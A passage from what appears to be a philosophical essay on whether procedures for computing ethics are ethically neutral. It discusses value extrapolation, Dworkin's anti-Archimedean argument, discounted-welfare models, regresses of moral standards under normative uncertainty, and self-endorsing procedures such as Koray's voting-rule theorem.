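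Christiano's deliberators would face Bob's difficulty if "what should be done" meant "whatever we eventually output", because they would have nothing to think about. It makes more sense to treat the process as a way of finding out what people ought to do. But then we need a reason to expect the deliberators to get it right. We have such a reason for the digits of pi, because we can prove that our methods for calculating them work.

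### When different starting points give different answers

Christiano's definition starts from one person, H, and a different person, or even the same one, might produce a different U. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* worried that the process would be chaotic, because H has to build a world from nothing and early decisions about it would affect all the later ones. For example, H might create attractive companions and never work on the problem. Another commenter suggested that H's real values might be largely selfish, in which case the simulated people would have the machine serve them instead of us.

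The process may also change the values it is meant to reveal. Christiano said that if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's proposal to give machines the values humanity would have if we knew more and thought better. Becoming smarter and better informed gradually alters what we want, so the result may reflect those improvements more than the people we were at the start.

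Yudkowsky hopes for a good deal of overlap, at least among people with normal brains, because they share a psychology and respond to similar arguments. He thinks many apparent conflicts of values might disappear if everyone knew all the facts and had a million years to think. A commenter on *By Which It May Be Judged* feared that human intuitions already diverge too widely for this, but neither of them can test it.

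If the answers differ, one response is to keep only the ought statements that every starting point leads to. "The chooser ought not to burn the building down" would probably remain, but there might be no verdict about Ann and Ben. Another response is to say that what the chooser ought to do is relative to a starting point, which brings back the charge of relativism. Smith would conclude that there was no moral fact.

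We could also combine the answers, but the result would depend on how. Suppose 60% of people would end up with a *k* of 0.2 and 40% with 0.4. A majority vote would give A, but averaging would give B, because the average *k* is 0.28, which is above 1/4. The computation can't determine which rule to use unless we have already built one into it, and choosing one looks very much like taking a moral position.

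Agreement wouldn't settle what we ought to do either. It would be stronger evidence if it came from people who had started with very different views, since they would be less likely to share the same mistakes. But a thousand copies of the paperclip machine would also agree after unlimited reflection, and nobody would take that as evidence that we ought to make paperclips.

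## Whether a claim about how to compute ethics is itself ethical

Someone who averages people's final values instead of putting them to a vote may call this a technical choice. Whether they are right depends on what the method is supposed to do. "Ethics is computed by procedure P" can mean at least four things, and a person can accept one of them without taking a moral position.

### Four readings of a procedure claim

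We test a reading by adding plain facts to it and checking whether together they imply an answer to a first-order question. In this example, P is a program that adds up benefits. The facts are that option A gives Ann and Ben a total of 11, option B gives them 10, and P therefore prints "the chooser ought to take A".

| Reading | What follows, given the facts | Does it settle what the chooser ought to do? |
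|---|---|---|
| P predicts what people judge | People would say that the chooser ought to take A | No |
| "Ought" means what P outputs | The sentence "the chooser ought to take A" is true | Only for people who use the word that way |
| P's outputs are correct | The chooser ought to take A | Yes |
| People ought to act on P's outputs | The chooser ought to take A | Yes |

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare a machine that simulates moral judgement to a weather model, and a machine that detects moral facts to a microscope. An engineer can build the simulator without deciding whether moral facts exist, since it only has to reproduce what people do. The detector requires such facts. It is also hard to check, because we can only compare its answers with moral principles and judgements we already accept.

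On the second reading, the claim is about what the word "ought" means. Someone who cares most about Ben could accept that "ought" means "has the larger total" in English, and look for another word to use when deciding what to do. But someone who accepts this definition and still uses "ought" to guide their choices has to conclude that the chooser should take A.

Either the third or the fourth reading can be true without the other. A program might always be correct but take 210 years to run, so nobody ought to wait for it. Another might be right 95% of the time when its users are right only 80% of the time, so they might have good reason to follow it without believing everything it prints. Either reading commits a person to A in the case of Ann and Ben.

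The added facts have to be purely descriptive. If we allowed "either P predicts people's judgements badly or the chooser ought to take A", even the first reading would imply that the chooser ought to take A, by the same reasoning as in Prior's sentence about tea.

We also need the facts to tell whether a claim is ethically neutral. Bloomfield, in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters*, calls a metaethical claim neutral about a moral claim if accepting or rejecting one is consistent with accepting or rejecting the other. His example is the claim that the world contains no mind-independent moral properties, which is compatible with either view of abortion. But Bentham's principle of utility would pass this test too, because whether it condemns abortion depends on the consequences. It fails only when we add the facts about those consequences.

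### Dworkin's argument

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that nobody could take a neutral view of morality from outside it. Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, attacked theories that he called Archimedean, after the Greek mathematician who wanted a fixed point from which to move the earth. These theories judge a whole body of belief using premises that owe nothing to it. He restated the argument in his 2011 book *Justice for Hedgehogs*. We can set it out in three steps:

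1. Claims about the status of morality have moral implications. For example, to call abortion objectively wrong is to say that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Someone who denies this implies that there is no moral objection to abortion in societies that approve of it.
2. Only moral claims can support or undermine moral claims.
3. Therefore, anyone who defends or attacks morality as a whole is already making moral claims, and there is no neutral standpoint outside ethics.

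Orsi (2020), in *Meta-ethical Disagreements*, reconstructs Dworkin's argument as a dilemma in which disputes about the status of morality are either merely verbal or really moral. Suppose two utilitarians agree that an act is right if and only if it maximises pleasure. One thinks being right is the same property as maximising pleasure, and the other thinks it is a further, non-natural property. They agree about which acts are right, and Dworkin thinks they differ only in their choice of words.

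Suppose one of them adds that an act is right because people in certain conditions would react positively to it. She must then accept that genocide would not be wrong if those people had no objection to it. Dworkin counts this as a moral claim, and a very controversial one.

A claim about a procedure can imply a similar commitment without stating it. Suppose that P gives the smaller benefit whatever weight people currently give it. If P's outputs would be correct in all circumstances, then a drug that changed that weight could change what the chooser ought to do. Someone who agrees with P's verdict today might still reject that implication. A fixed function like Yudkowsky's would not have it.

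### Whether claims about morality's status have moral implications

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn holds that moral statements express practical attitudes, and has tried to explain how we can still call them true, a position he calls quasi-realism. In his comment on Dworkin's article, Blackburn (1996) agreed that "it is true that slavery is bad" adds nothing to "slavery is bad", a point he complained he had been making for years. But he objected that his theory explains what moral judgements do and doesn't compete with any of them. Quasi-realists condemn genocide like everybody else. If ordinary belief in moral objectivity consists only of moral claims, as Dworkin maintains, quasi-realists don't ask anyone to give it up. Because Dworkin thought they did, Blackburn inferred that he was still reading some metaphysics into ordinary belief.

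Dworkin (1997) dismissed the claim to priority as "sad and false" and called Blackburn's defence of his position self-defeating. Dworkin had originally argued that a quasi-realist must find something to disagree with. One candidate is "it is a real fact that genocide is wrong". If this is only an emphatic way of saying that genocide is wrong, the quasi-realist has to agree with it, and quasi-realism is then no different from the view it was supposed to replace.

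This makes it hard to say how quasi-realism differs from realism, but it doesn't show that Blackburn's explanation is a moral claim. A theory of what people are doing when they judge that the chooser ought to take B is compatible with either verdict about Ann and Ben, just as a forecast of their judgements is.

Dworkin's argument against emotivism, an older view that moral statements only express feelings, has a different problem. An emotivist says that "abortion is wrong" is neither true nor false. Dworkin reasons that "it is true that abortion is wrong" just repeats "abortion is wrong", so the emotivist is denying that abortion is wrong. Swan (2002), in *Emotivism and Deflationary Truth*, answers that calling a statement true may add nothing to it, but it doesn't follow that every grammatical sentence can be true. For example, someone who points out that "Hooray for Ben!" isn't true has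 not taken sides against Ben. The emotivist thinks "abortion is wrong" is more like a cheer than it looks, which is a view about language, possibly a mistaken one, and not an opinion about abortion.

Dworkin takes the sentence "There is no right answer to the question of whether slavery is wicked" to imply that slavery is not wicked. Bloomfield argues that this inference fails. The reasoning would be that if there is no right answer, it is false that slavery is wicked. But by the same reasoning, it is false that slavery is not wicked, so slavery would be both wicked and not wicked. Bloomfield adds that an abolitionist and a slave trader could agree that there is a right answer but disagree about what it is.

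However, the sentence isn't neutral by Bloomfield's own test. An abolitionist who thinks slavery is wicked can't consistently accept that the question has no right answer. In a discussion Bloomfield reports, Gilbert Harman pointed out that the sentence rules out both sides' views, though it doesn't imply that either side is right. So Dworkin seems wrong that this kind of scepticism condones slavery, but right that it isn't morally neutral.

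According to Bloomfield, James Dreier argued that neutrality depends on what a person is committed to, not on how someone else might interpret their words. Dreier also developed a neutral version of the theory that rightness depends on people's reactions. This suggests that even the genocide example doesn't count against every theory of that type. The first step of Dworkin's argument is therefore true of some claims about morality's status and false of others, so we have to test each one separately.

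### Whether only moral claims can support moral claims

*How Far Can You Go with Quietism?* (Lang 2010) explains that Dworkin bases the second step in *Justice for Hedgehogs* on Hume's law, which he calls Hume's principle. Philosophers often use this law to cast doubt on moral objectivity, but Dworkin uses it to protect morality, since it seems to imply that no discovery in science or metaphysics could show our moral beliefs to be false.

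Russ Shafer-Landau objected that facts might refute a claim that they couldn't establish. For example, if Jones was in a bank when someone robbed it, that doesn't prove he was the robber, but if he was somewhere else, he couldn't have been. Daniel Star gave the example of an asteroid that nobody can stop. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that nobody ought to stop it.

Lang thinks that Dworkin can answer both objections. Dworkin counts "ought implies can" as a moral principle, so he would say that Star used a moral premise. The dispute with sceptics is about special moral particles, which Dworkin jokingly called "morons". If their existence could not help to show that torture is wrong, their absence could not help to show that it isn't. This is convincing about the particles, but more ordinary facts might undermine a moral belief.

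Otsuka (1996) imagines a modest sceptic who agrees that torturing babies is wrong but denies that it would be wrong if nobody thought so. She thinks of morality as most of us think of taste. Chocolate is delicious, but it wouldn't be if it disgusted everybody. Dworkin could reply that we are more confident that torture would still be wrong than we are of any sceptical argument, and that this belief fits well with our other convictions. Otsuka suggests that this confidence comes from what societies need to survive. Societies without strong rules against killing and torture would have died out, and the rules would be too weak if people thought they were mere conventions. Societies don't depend on table manners in this way, so we are more willing to see those as conventional.

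To show why the explanation matters, he describes a person at a party who suddenly becomes certain that life is meaningless. The belief is stronger than any other they hold, and it fits with their other beliefs about value, which have all become equally gloomy. A friend suggests that somebody has put LSD in the drinks. If the friend is right, the strength of the belief is no longer a reason to trust it, though the drug wouldn't prove that life has meaning.

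A related argument is that we have no reason to hold moral beliefs unless moral truths caused them. Orsi reports Dworkin's answer in *Justice for Hedgehogs*, which is that this requirement is itself a moral claim. Nobody thinks that a moral truth caused us to believe it, so by its own standard we have no reason to accept it. But the principle behind the party example doesn't look moral. It is about when to trust a belief, and we would apply it the same way to somebody who had taken LSD and thought the furniture was moving. If the principle isn't moral, facts about the origins of moral beliefs can weaken our reasons for holding them without any moral premise. But we can't work out from those facts what to do about Ann and Ben.

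Hume's law also helps Dworkin less than he thinks, because a sceptic can easily satisfy it. Lang considers a sceptic who argues that nothing is right or wrong because there are no non-natural properties. Dworkin would reject this as an attack from outside morality. But the sceptic can add the principle "no moral claim is true unless a non-natural property makes it true, so don't accept one unless you can vouch for such a property". Lang counts this as a moral principle because it gives practical advice to people engaged in moral argument. With this premise the sceptic's argument complies with Hume's law, though the principle may be implausible for other reasons.

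Prior's dilemma weakens the argument further. Dworkin assumes that denying a moral claim is also a moral claim, which is why he counts the sceptic as having moral opinions. If he is right, Humberstone's version of the dilemma shows that some non-moral statements entail moral ones. So Dworkin can't keep this assumption and also hold that Hume's law has no exceptions. Bloomfield discusses similar exceptions, which Peter Vranas raised with him, and thinks they leave the ordinary distinction between moral and non-moral claims intact.

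The repaired versions of Hume's law would still rule out deriving "torture is wrong" from facts about particles. They are less useful against a sceptic who thinks that nothing is obligatory. In Russell's models, at least one possible world is always superb, so something is always obligatory, even if it is only something trivial, such as that it either rains or doesn't. Russell therefore assumes in her theorem that this sceptic is mistaken.

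Lang concludes that Dworkin's argument depends instead on the idea that only considerations that seem relevant in ordinary moral argument can affect a moral claim. The idea is plausible but vague, since people often ignore things that matter when they argue. But it applies easily to procedure claims. If someone defends option A because a program chose it, it is clearly relevant that the program gives no special weight to the worse-off person.

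Bloomfield and Kenneth Ehrenberg argue that Dworkin's conclusion undermines itself. "There is no neutral standpoint outside ethics" is a claim about ethics as a whole, and it doesn't tell anyone what to do about slavery or about Ann and Ben. It seems to be the kind of claim that Dworkin says nobody can make. Lang answers that Dworkin needs to deny only that morality rests on metaethical foundations, and can admit that this denial belongs to metaethics. That seems the best response, but it requires giving up the third step as stated.

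### Ethical consequences without ethical content

Another reply to Dworkin is that a claim can have ethical consequences without being an ethical claim. "The bridge has collapsed" is a claim about a bridge, but it has consequences for what a bus driver ought to do. We also need a moral premise to derive those consequences, such as that drivers ought not to endanger their passengers. With the third reading, that P's outputs are correct, we need only the fact that P printed "the chooser ought to take A" to conclude that the chooser ought to take A.

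Even so, its subject is a program. It resembles Karmo's sentence "Everything that Alfie says is true", which commits us to more than we may realise if Alfie has opinions about ethics. Someone could accept that P's outputs are correct because a trusted friend told them so, without having thought about adding up benefits. We might hesitate to call that an ethical belief, but it still commits them to A, so they can't answer Ben's complaint by saying they only made a claim about software.

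People can also agree about whether every act is right or wrong and still disagree about morality. Tristram McPherson describes two theists who both accept utilitarianism and believe that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if God approves of it. One thinks God's approval makes the act right, and the other doesn't. McPherson considers this a metaethical disagreement between people with the same moral theory. Orsi replies that what makes an act right is itself a moral question, and that a God who makes acts right would deserve a different kind of respect from one who merely recognises that they are right.

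Two users of a program could disagree in the same way about whether its outputs make acts right or only report that they are. Adding facts and checking verdicts would not reveal their disagreement. If Orsi is correct, our test can show that a claim about a procedure involves a moral position, but it can't always show that a claim is morally neutral.

Orsi himself thinks that many metaethical disputes are normative, because they are about how people should conduct a moral argument, but not moral in the usual sense. He cites David Enoch's argument against theories on which moral judgements only report or express attitudes. Tossing a coin can be a fair way to settle a mere difference in preferences, but when people disagree about a moral question, it often seems right for each to stand their ground. These theories therefore seem to give bad advice about handling moral disagreement. The "should"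 in such advice may be about good reasoning or productive conversation. Orsi argues that even if it is a moral "should", it doesn't determine which acts are right.

This fits some procedure claims well. Leibniz wanted people to write their arguments in exact symbols so that others could check them. Ann's and Ben's supporters could both take that advice. But Ben's supporters would have to give up their case to follow the advice "Settle moral questions by adding up benefits." Enoch's coin is harder to classify. It doesn't favour either option, yet anyone who says the chooser ought to toss it and act on the result is telling the chooser what to do.

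### The standard in *Bounded Morality*

*Bounded Morality* is the work in which Kanwal and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many beings an agent considers and how far ahead it looks. They write that they don't argue for any particular moral values or ethical theory. But they also define the true moral value of a sequence of actions as

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …,

where U₀ is welfare now, U₁ is welfare one step later, and so on. Welfare at each step is a sum with one term for each being and one for each pair of beings in which one directly affects the other. The number γ is between 0 and 1, so welfare counts for less the later it comes. The best actions are those with the highest total.

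The definition settles several moral disputes, including whether later welfare matters less simply because it is later. Kanwal and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in their example about a moderator on a social network. If each step were a year, a loss in fifty years would be multiplied by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A loss today would then count for nearly twice as much as a hundred equal losses in fifty years, which many people would reject.

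The choice of γ can also change which action is correct. With γ at 0.9, a moderator who looks far enough ahead does best to sanction only the two extremists and leave the connecting user alone. If we rerun the model with γ at 0.5 and no limit on how far ahead the moderator looks, changing nothing else, that option scores about −0.25. Sanctioning the connecting user as well scores about −0.12, so it is now the better choice, even though the sanctions have the same effects as before.

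People also dispute whether it matters how an outcome comes about. In the example, sanctioning the connecting user is a mistake only because that user's resentment spreads. Someone might object that the sanction would punish this user, who is less extreme than the other two, for having the wrong connections. The formula gives that objection no weight unless our description of the outcome includes who deserved what.

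The definition does not settle the case of Ann and Ben. If the only terms are each person's benefit, A ranks higher. But if Ann and Ben affect each other, we can add a term for the pair, such as *k* times the smaller benefit, and B then ranks higher if *k* is large enough.

With three people, the definition does exclude the worse-off program's standard. Suppose that each person gets a benefit of either 1 or 0. The worse-off program ranks the outcome in which all three benefit above the other seven, and it ranks those seven equally. No sum of terms for individuals and pairs can produce that ranking:

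1. Add the scores of the four outcomes in which all three people benefit or exactly one does.
2. Subtract the scores of the four outcomes in which exactly two people benefit or nobody does.
3. Each value of an individual or pair term now appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so the result must be zero.
4. On the worse-off program's ranking, the result is the top score minus the score that the other seven outcomes share, which is not zero.

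A defender could add a fourth "being", such as the community, whose welfare depends on the smallest benefit, but adding it for this purpose would be a decision about what matters.

Kanwal and colleagues could reply that the definition is only a modelling assumption. They say that by moral progress they mean doing better by a fixed objective, not getting closer to a uniquely correct morality. All their results would then be conditional on value being the discounted sum. Such conditional claims are neutral, since someone who denies that value is the discounted sum can still accept them.

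We can check the defence by changing the objective and seeing which results remain. The trade-off between considering more people and looking further ahead remains, because welfare doesn't appear in the formula for the amount of computation required. An agent that cared only about the worse-off would face the same trade-off.

Kanwal and colleagues' account of ethical theories depends on an ethical choice. They treat utilitarianism, contractualism and other theories as different ways of saving effort, each efficient in certain conditions, rather than as rival accounts of moral truth. In their model, a contractualist chooses the option whose worst-off person does best, which is B in the case of Ann and Ben. This choice loses 1 if true value is the total benefit, while the utilitarian's choice of A loses 4 if true value is the smaller benefit. A lack of computing power can't explain either loss,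 because the case has only two people, one step and no uncertainty. Kanwal and colleagues allow that people may also disagree about welfare itself. But that disagreement is a large part of what divides the theories, and the model can't represent them as shortcuts to a common goal without first choosing the goal.

They also recommend that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the right goals, focus on how those systems allocate and expand their capacity for moral reasoning, rather than on learning human morality. This is a procedure claim on the fourth reading, and the modelling defence doesn't cover it, because advice about what to build doesn't depend on an assumption that the builders may reject. With γ at 0.5, a more powerful moderator that looked further ahead would still sanction the connecting user. If that sanction is wrong, the moderator needs a different objective,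 which extra capacity won't provide.

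## Procedures that judge themselves and the regress of standards

To find a better objective by examining its own standard, a procedure would need a second standard, and someone could then ask what supports that one. A similar difficulty appears in ordinary logic, even when nobody disputes the premises.

### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a short geometrical argument but wants to know why it has to accept the conclusion. With Ann and Ben in place of the geometry, the premises are:

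1. The chooser ought to take whichever option has the larger total.
2. Option A has the larger total.

Achilles replies that anyone who accepts these two premises must accept that the chooser ought to take A. The tortoise asks him to write that down, so he adds a third premise: "If 1 and 2 are true, the chooser ought to take A." The tortoise accepts this too, but says the conclusion now depends on a fourth premise: "If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the chooser ought to take A." Achilles keeps adding premises and never reaches the conclusion.

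The usual lesson is that writing down a rule of inference as another premise is no substitute for using it. Programs avoid Achilles' problem because a computer carries out each instruction without needing another instruction that tells it to. For example, users of Isabelle can read and change their axioms, but the program that applies them must already be running. A moral procedure therefore can't list everything it relies on among its premises. If we added "now apply the standard above" to the list, something would still have to apply that line.

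This doesn't show that moral standards are arbitrary. The tortoise doesn't object to any of the premises, whereas Ben's supporters reject the first. The tortoise could also stall the worse-off program in the same way, so its questions give no reason to prefer either standard.

### Lokhorst's program for testing moral logics

In 2011 Lokhorst described a program that judges moral logics. It combines Mally's axioms, which make everything that is the case obligatory in classical logic, with each of seven other logics in turn. A separate module called Meta then checks whether four formulas follow. It uses a theorem prover to look for proofs and two other programs to look for countermodels. Three of the formulas are unwanted:

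- A → OA: whatever is the case ought to be the case.
- OA → A: whatever ought to be the case is the case.
- O(A or B) → (OA or OB): someone who ought to pay in cash or by cheque either ought to pay in cash or ought to pay by cheque.

The fourth, OA → not O(not-A), which means that obligations never conflict, is wanted. Meta accepts a logic if the wanted formula follows from it and none of the unwanted ones do.

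| Logic | A → OA | OA → A | O(A or B) → (OA or OB) | OA → not O(not-A) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak logic of strict implication | Follows | Follows | Follows | Follows | No |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | Follows | Follows | Follows | Follows | No |
| Heyting's intuitionistic logic | Follows | Doesn't | Doesn't | Follows | No |
| R | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | No |
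| RM | Doesn't | Doesn't | Follows | Doesn't | No |
| RM3 | Doesn't | Follows | Follows | Follows | No |
| KR | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | Follows | Yes |

R is a relevance logic, in which "if A, then B" requires a connection between A and B, and the last three logics strengthen it in different ways. Some of the results would be very hard to get by hand. The prover took several hours to derive the first two formulas in Łukasiewicz's logic, and each proof is about a hundred lines long. R and KR are undecidable, so Meta's search could in principle have run forever, although it ended in these cases.

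Only KR passes. Lokhorst suggests a further criterion, that a logic shouldn't derive an ought from facts. More exactly, it shouldn't contain any theorem of the form A → OB or A → not OB in which neither A nor B mentions obligation. He says only R, of the seven, meets this criterion. But R fails the fourth test, so a robot that applied all five criteria would reject all seven logics.

In KR a contradiction implies everything, which is why KR passes the fourth test and also why it fails the fifth. Suppose that A and not-A are both obligatory. By Mally's second axiom, "A and not-A" is then obligatory as well. Because this contradiction implies everything, it would also be obligatory that the unconditionally obligatory implies its own negation, which conflicts with Mally's third and fifth axioms taken together. That is roughly why obligations can't conflict in KR. But a contradiction also implies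 oughts. "If it is raining and not raining, Nigel ought to break his promise" is a theorem of KR, although its first half is only about the weather.

The result therefore depends mostly on the criteria, which Lokhorst chose. The fourth is controversial because of cases like the incompatible promises to two friends. If we drop that criterion and keep the ban on deriving oughts from facts, the program should choose R. Meta can't make this change itself, because its criteria are fixed by the design. Lokhorst calls the design a proof of concept, and it shows that a machine can compare logics by given criteria.

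Adding a second module to judge Meta's criteria would only raise the same problem about the second module's criteria. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern. An agent that corrects its own mistakes has to assess its performance, but it can also fail at assessment. If it must correct those failures too, it has to assess its assessments, and so on without end. Possible ways out include relying on feedback from the environment and settling for imperfect self-correction, but each has drawbacks. A robot that keeps dropping cups can learn from the broken pieces, but it is much less clear what feedback it could use to learn that obligations can conflict.

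### Being unsure which standard is correct

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral standard is correct. Suppose the chooser knows all the facts about Ann and Ben, but is 60% confident that adding benefits is the correct standard and 40% confident that favouring the worse-off is.

One rule is to follow the likeliest standard, which picks A. Another is to weight each standard's score by the credence in it:

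- Option A: 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.0
- Option B: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0

This rule picks B because the options differ more on the worse-off standard than on the adding standard. But it assumes that a point on one standard is worth the same as a point on the other. If a point of smaller benefit is worth 0.3 points of total benefit, A wins, 6.72 to 6.6. The options tie if it is worth 0.375 points.

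Weighting the scores reproduces the compromise program, which scored each option by its total plus *k* times its smaller benefit. Dividing the weighted scores by 0.6 gives 11 + ⅔ × 1 for A and 10 + ⅔ × 5 for B, so *k* is now ⅔. This value depends on both the chooser's credences and an assumption about how the scales compare.

The two rules conflict, so the chooser has to decide between them. A chooser who is unsure which rule is right could follow the one more likely to be right or give weight to both, but this is the same choice again, one level up.

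Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns this regress into an argument. Suppose that a rule for choosing applies only to people who are confident enough that it is correct. Now consider an agent who reasons flawlessly at no cost but has no special insight into which moral principles are true:

1. The agent may rationally choose an option only if some true rule permits it and applies to the agent.
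2. If the agent has any credence in a rival rule at the same level that forbids the option, the first rule doesn't apply unless a true higher-level rule permits the choice in light of that uncertainty, and itself applies to the agent.
3. At every level, a reasonable agent has some credence in a rule that forbids the option.
4. Therefore, the agent may never rationally choose anything.

Tarsney finds this conclusion unacceptable and infers that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it. The alternative is to find a fault in one of the argument's steps.

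### Trammell's fixed point

In 2021 the economist Philip Trammell showed how the third step could fail. Under certain conditions, the rules grow closer as one moves up the levels, until they agree.

Suppose that the chooser now has 90% credence in adding benefits and 10% in favouring the worse-off, and that the scores are comparable. The chooser also has 50% credence in each of two rules for combining the scores. The average rule weights the scores by credence, as before. The cautious rule takes the midpoint between that average and the option's lowest possible score. For A, the average is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10 and the lowest score is 1, so the cautious rule gives 5.5. At the next level, we treat 10 and 5.5 as A's two possible scores, each with 50% credence, and apply both rules again.

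| Level | A, average rule | A, cautious rule | B, average rule | B, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 7.75 | 6.63 | 8.38 | 7.81 |
| 3 | 7.19 | 6.91 | 8.09 | 7.95 |
| Limit | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

At the first level, the average rule picks A and the cautious rule picks B. From the second level on, both rules pick B, and the scores settle at 7 and 8. The chooser is still unsure at every level which rule is right, but knows to choose B.

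Trammell's theorem assumes that the chooser has credence in only a finite number of rules and that the true rule is the same at every level. Each rule must score every option on a shared scale and be continuous, meaning that small changes in the scores it starts from make only small changes in its result. When the possible scores for an option differ, every rule must give that option a score strictly between the highest and the lowest. Trammell can drop the continuity condition and the assumption about the true rule, but then the levels may have to continue beyond all the finite ones.

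The compromise requirement excludes some familiar rules. One is to follow the most likely standard, which gives A a score of 11, the highest available, so the theorem doesn't cover the chooser's original dilemma. Another excluded rule scores each option by the lowest score it might deserve. If the chooser has even 1% credence in that rule at every level and the rest in the average rule, A's score eventually falls to 1 and B's to 5. Trammell calls such rules infectious. If the chooser also has some credence in a rule that scores each option by the highest score it might deserve, the range never narrows.

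Tarsney considers the conditions too strong for a general solution. Many moral theories don't score options on a common scale, and a reasonable person may have some credence in infinitely many rules. The theorem also doesn't help someone who doubts that rules ought to compromise, since that is a further uncertainty.

Even when the conditions hold, the result depends on the chooser's credences. With 90% credence in the average rule instead of 50%, A would win by about 9.18 to 9.09. The levels determine what it makes sense to do given a set of credences, and someone with badly mistaken credences can reach an equally stable answer.

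### Stopping the regress

According to Tarsney, Brian Weatherson takes the regress as a reason to reject all rules for moral uncertainty. On this view, people ought to do what the true moral standard requires, whatever they believe about it. If the correct standard is to add benefits, the chooser ought to take A, regardless of their 40% credence in the other standard.

This view prevents the regress, but it has an odd consequence. In Tarsney's example, someone has heard compelling arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong. Suppose that eating it is actually permissible, and slightly better for them than any other diet. The view then implies that they ought to eat the meat, in every interesting sense of "ought", even though they are almost certain that it is wrong. Most of us would think something was amiss with a person who did that.

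Tarsney prefers to stop one level higher. He holds that being rational in practice means responding well to one's beliefs about what there is reason to do, and he provisionally identifies this with following the average rule. That rule applies even to people who doubt it, so they don't need a third level. If the credences are the original 60% and 40% and the scores are comparable, the chooser rationally ought to take B. This seems better than ignoring the chooser's doubts. But this "ought" concerns only rationality, so A may still be morally right. A person who rejects the average rule may also feel held to someone else's standard, and Tarsney accepts this as a consequence of stopping there.

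Tarsney reports Andrew Sepielli's suggestion that someone might act on a moral rule as long as no doubt about it comes to mind. Similarly, Sepielli wouldn't bet his life on which string of his guitar is which, but he can play a chord without thinking about it, while on a banjo he has to stop and work it out. This explains how people manage to act, but Sepielli concedes that it doesn't show they are right to ignore the doubt.

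Designers of machines have to decide which doubts a machine will take into account. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that designers who try to avoid arbitrary choices face a regress like the one about moral uncertainty. Robinson finds the existing proposals for where to stop either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

A well-known toy problem shows how easily the stopping point in a design can go unnoticed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an example from David Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can bake a cake, kill three people, or first ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical,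 and killing earns 3 if killing is. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong guess earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the agent learns to ask.

Knoks and Slavkovik note that if the reward function is the moral standard, killing three people is the best thing to do whenever the companion says so. The designers represented the agent's apparently moral uncertainty as uncertainty about which of two situations it is in. They had already fixed the reward for each act in each situation, and the agent is certain of those rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik don't discuss the regress, but they use metanormative theory, the study of what moral and other norms have in common, to clarify what it means to call such an agent's behaviour moral. On their analysis, a separate reward function has to represent the moral standard,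 and "right" and "good" apply to the agent's acts only relative to that function. This makes it clear which standard a designer has chosen, but not whether anyone should choose it.

### Procedures that choose themselves

A procedure is self-endorsing if it selects itself when used to choose among procedures. Self-endorsement may be a mark of a good procedure, but it does not decide between the two programs for Ann and Ben. Using the adding program leads to A, and using the worse-off program leads to B. Each program ranks its own result higher and therefore selects itself, so both are self-endorsing, at least in this case.

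The American philosopher David Lewis examined the same question about inductive methods, which predict new cases from old ones. We can use such a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. In 1971 Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and he argued that it would be unreasonable to adopt a modest one. He compared a modest method to a consumer magazine that recommends buying a different consumer magazine, since readers who trusted it completely would have to stop trusting it.

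Lewis didn't think immodesty was enough. By his calculation, the only immodest method in a well-known family was sometimes the one that predicts that the future will match past frequencies exactly. After seeing a single white swan, a person using it would be certain that the next swan will be white, and nobody should reason like that even if the method recommends itself.

The economist Semih Koray proved a striking result about voting rules in 2000. Suppose that people who are going to vote on some options first have to choose a voting rule, and that they care only about which option each rule would select. They can then rank the rules by their outcomes and apply a voting rule to that ranking. For example, suppose voters rank three options as follows:

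| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | Y | Z |
| 35% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | Y | X |

If the option with the most first places wins, X is elected. If the top two go to a run-off, Y beats X by 60% to 40%. So if these voters use the first rule to choose between the two rules, the 60% who prefer Y vote for the run-off, and the first rule is rejected.

Koray considered rules that treat all options alike and elect any option that everybody ranks first. He proved that such a rule selects itself for all possible rankings and against every finite set of rivals only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. If Ann is the dictator, she can choose her own dictatorship when asked which rule to use, because no other rule gives her an outcome she likes better.

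The theorem shows that requiring a voting rule to select itself in every situation can exclude the fairer procedures and leave only one that most people would reject. This doesn't rule out every voting rule in actual use, since a rule could still select itself in most realistic situations. Voters may also care about whether a rule is fair, not only about who wins.

A standard that fails to endorse itself isn't always faulty either. Suppose Ann and Ben would each lose 1 from worrying about being at the mercy of the adding program. Using it would then produce a total of 9, while using the worse-off program would still produce 10, so by the adding standard, people should use the worse-off program. This is consistent, because adding benefits can be the correct standard for judging outcomes even if using another procedure produces a higher total.

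### Contradiction, regress and circularity

Someone who accepts the instruction "always do what program P outputs" faces a contradiction if P outputs "don't do what P outputs", because nobody could obey both. The instruction needs changing, for example by limiting it to questions other than which program to obey.

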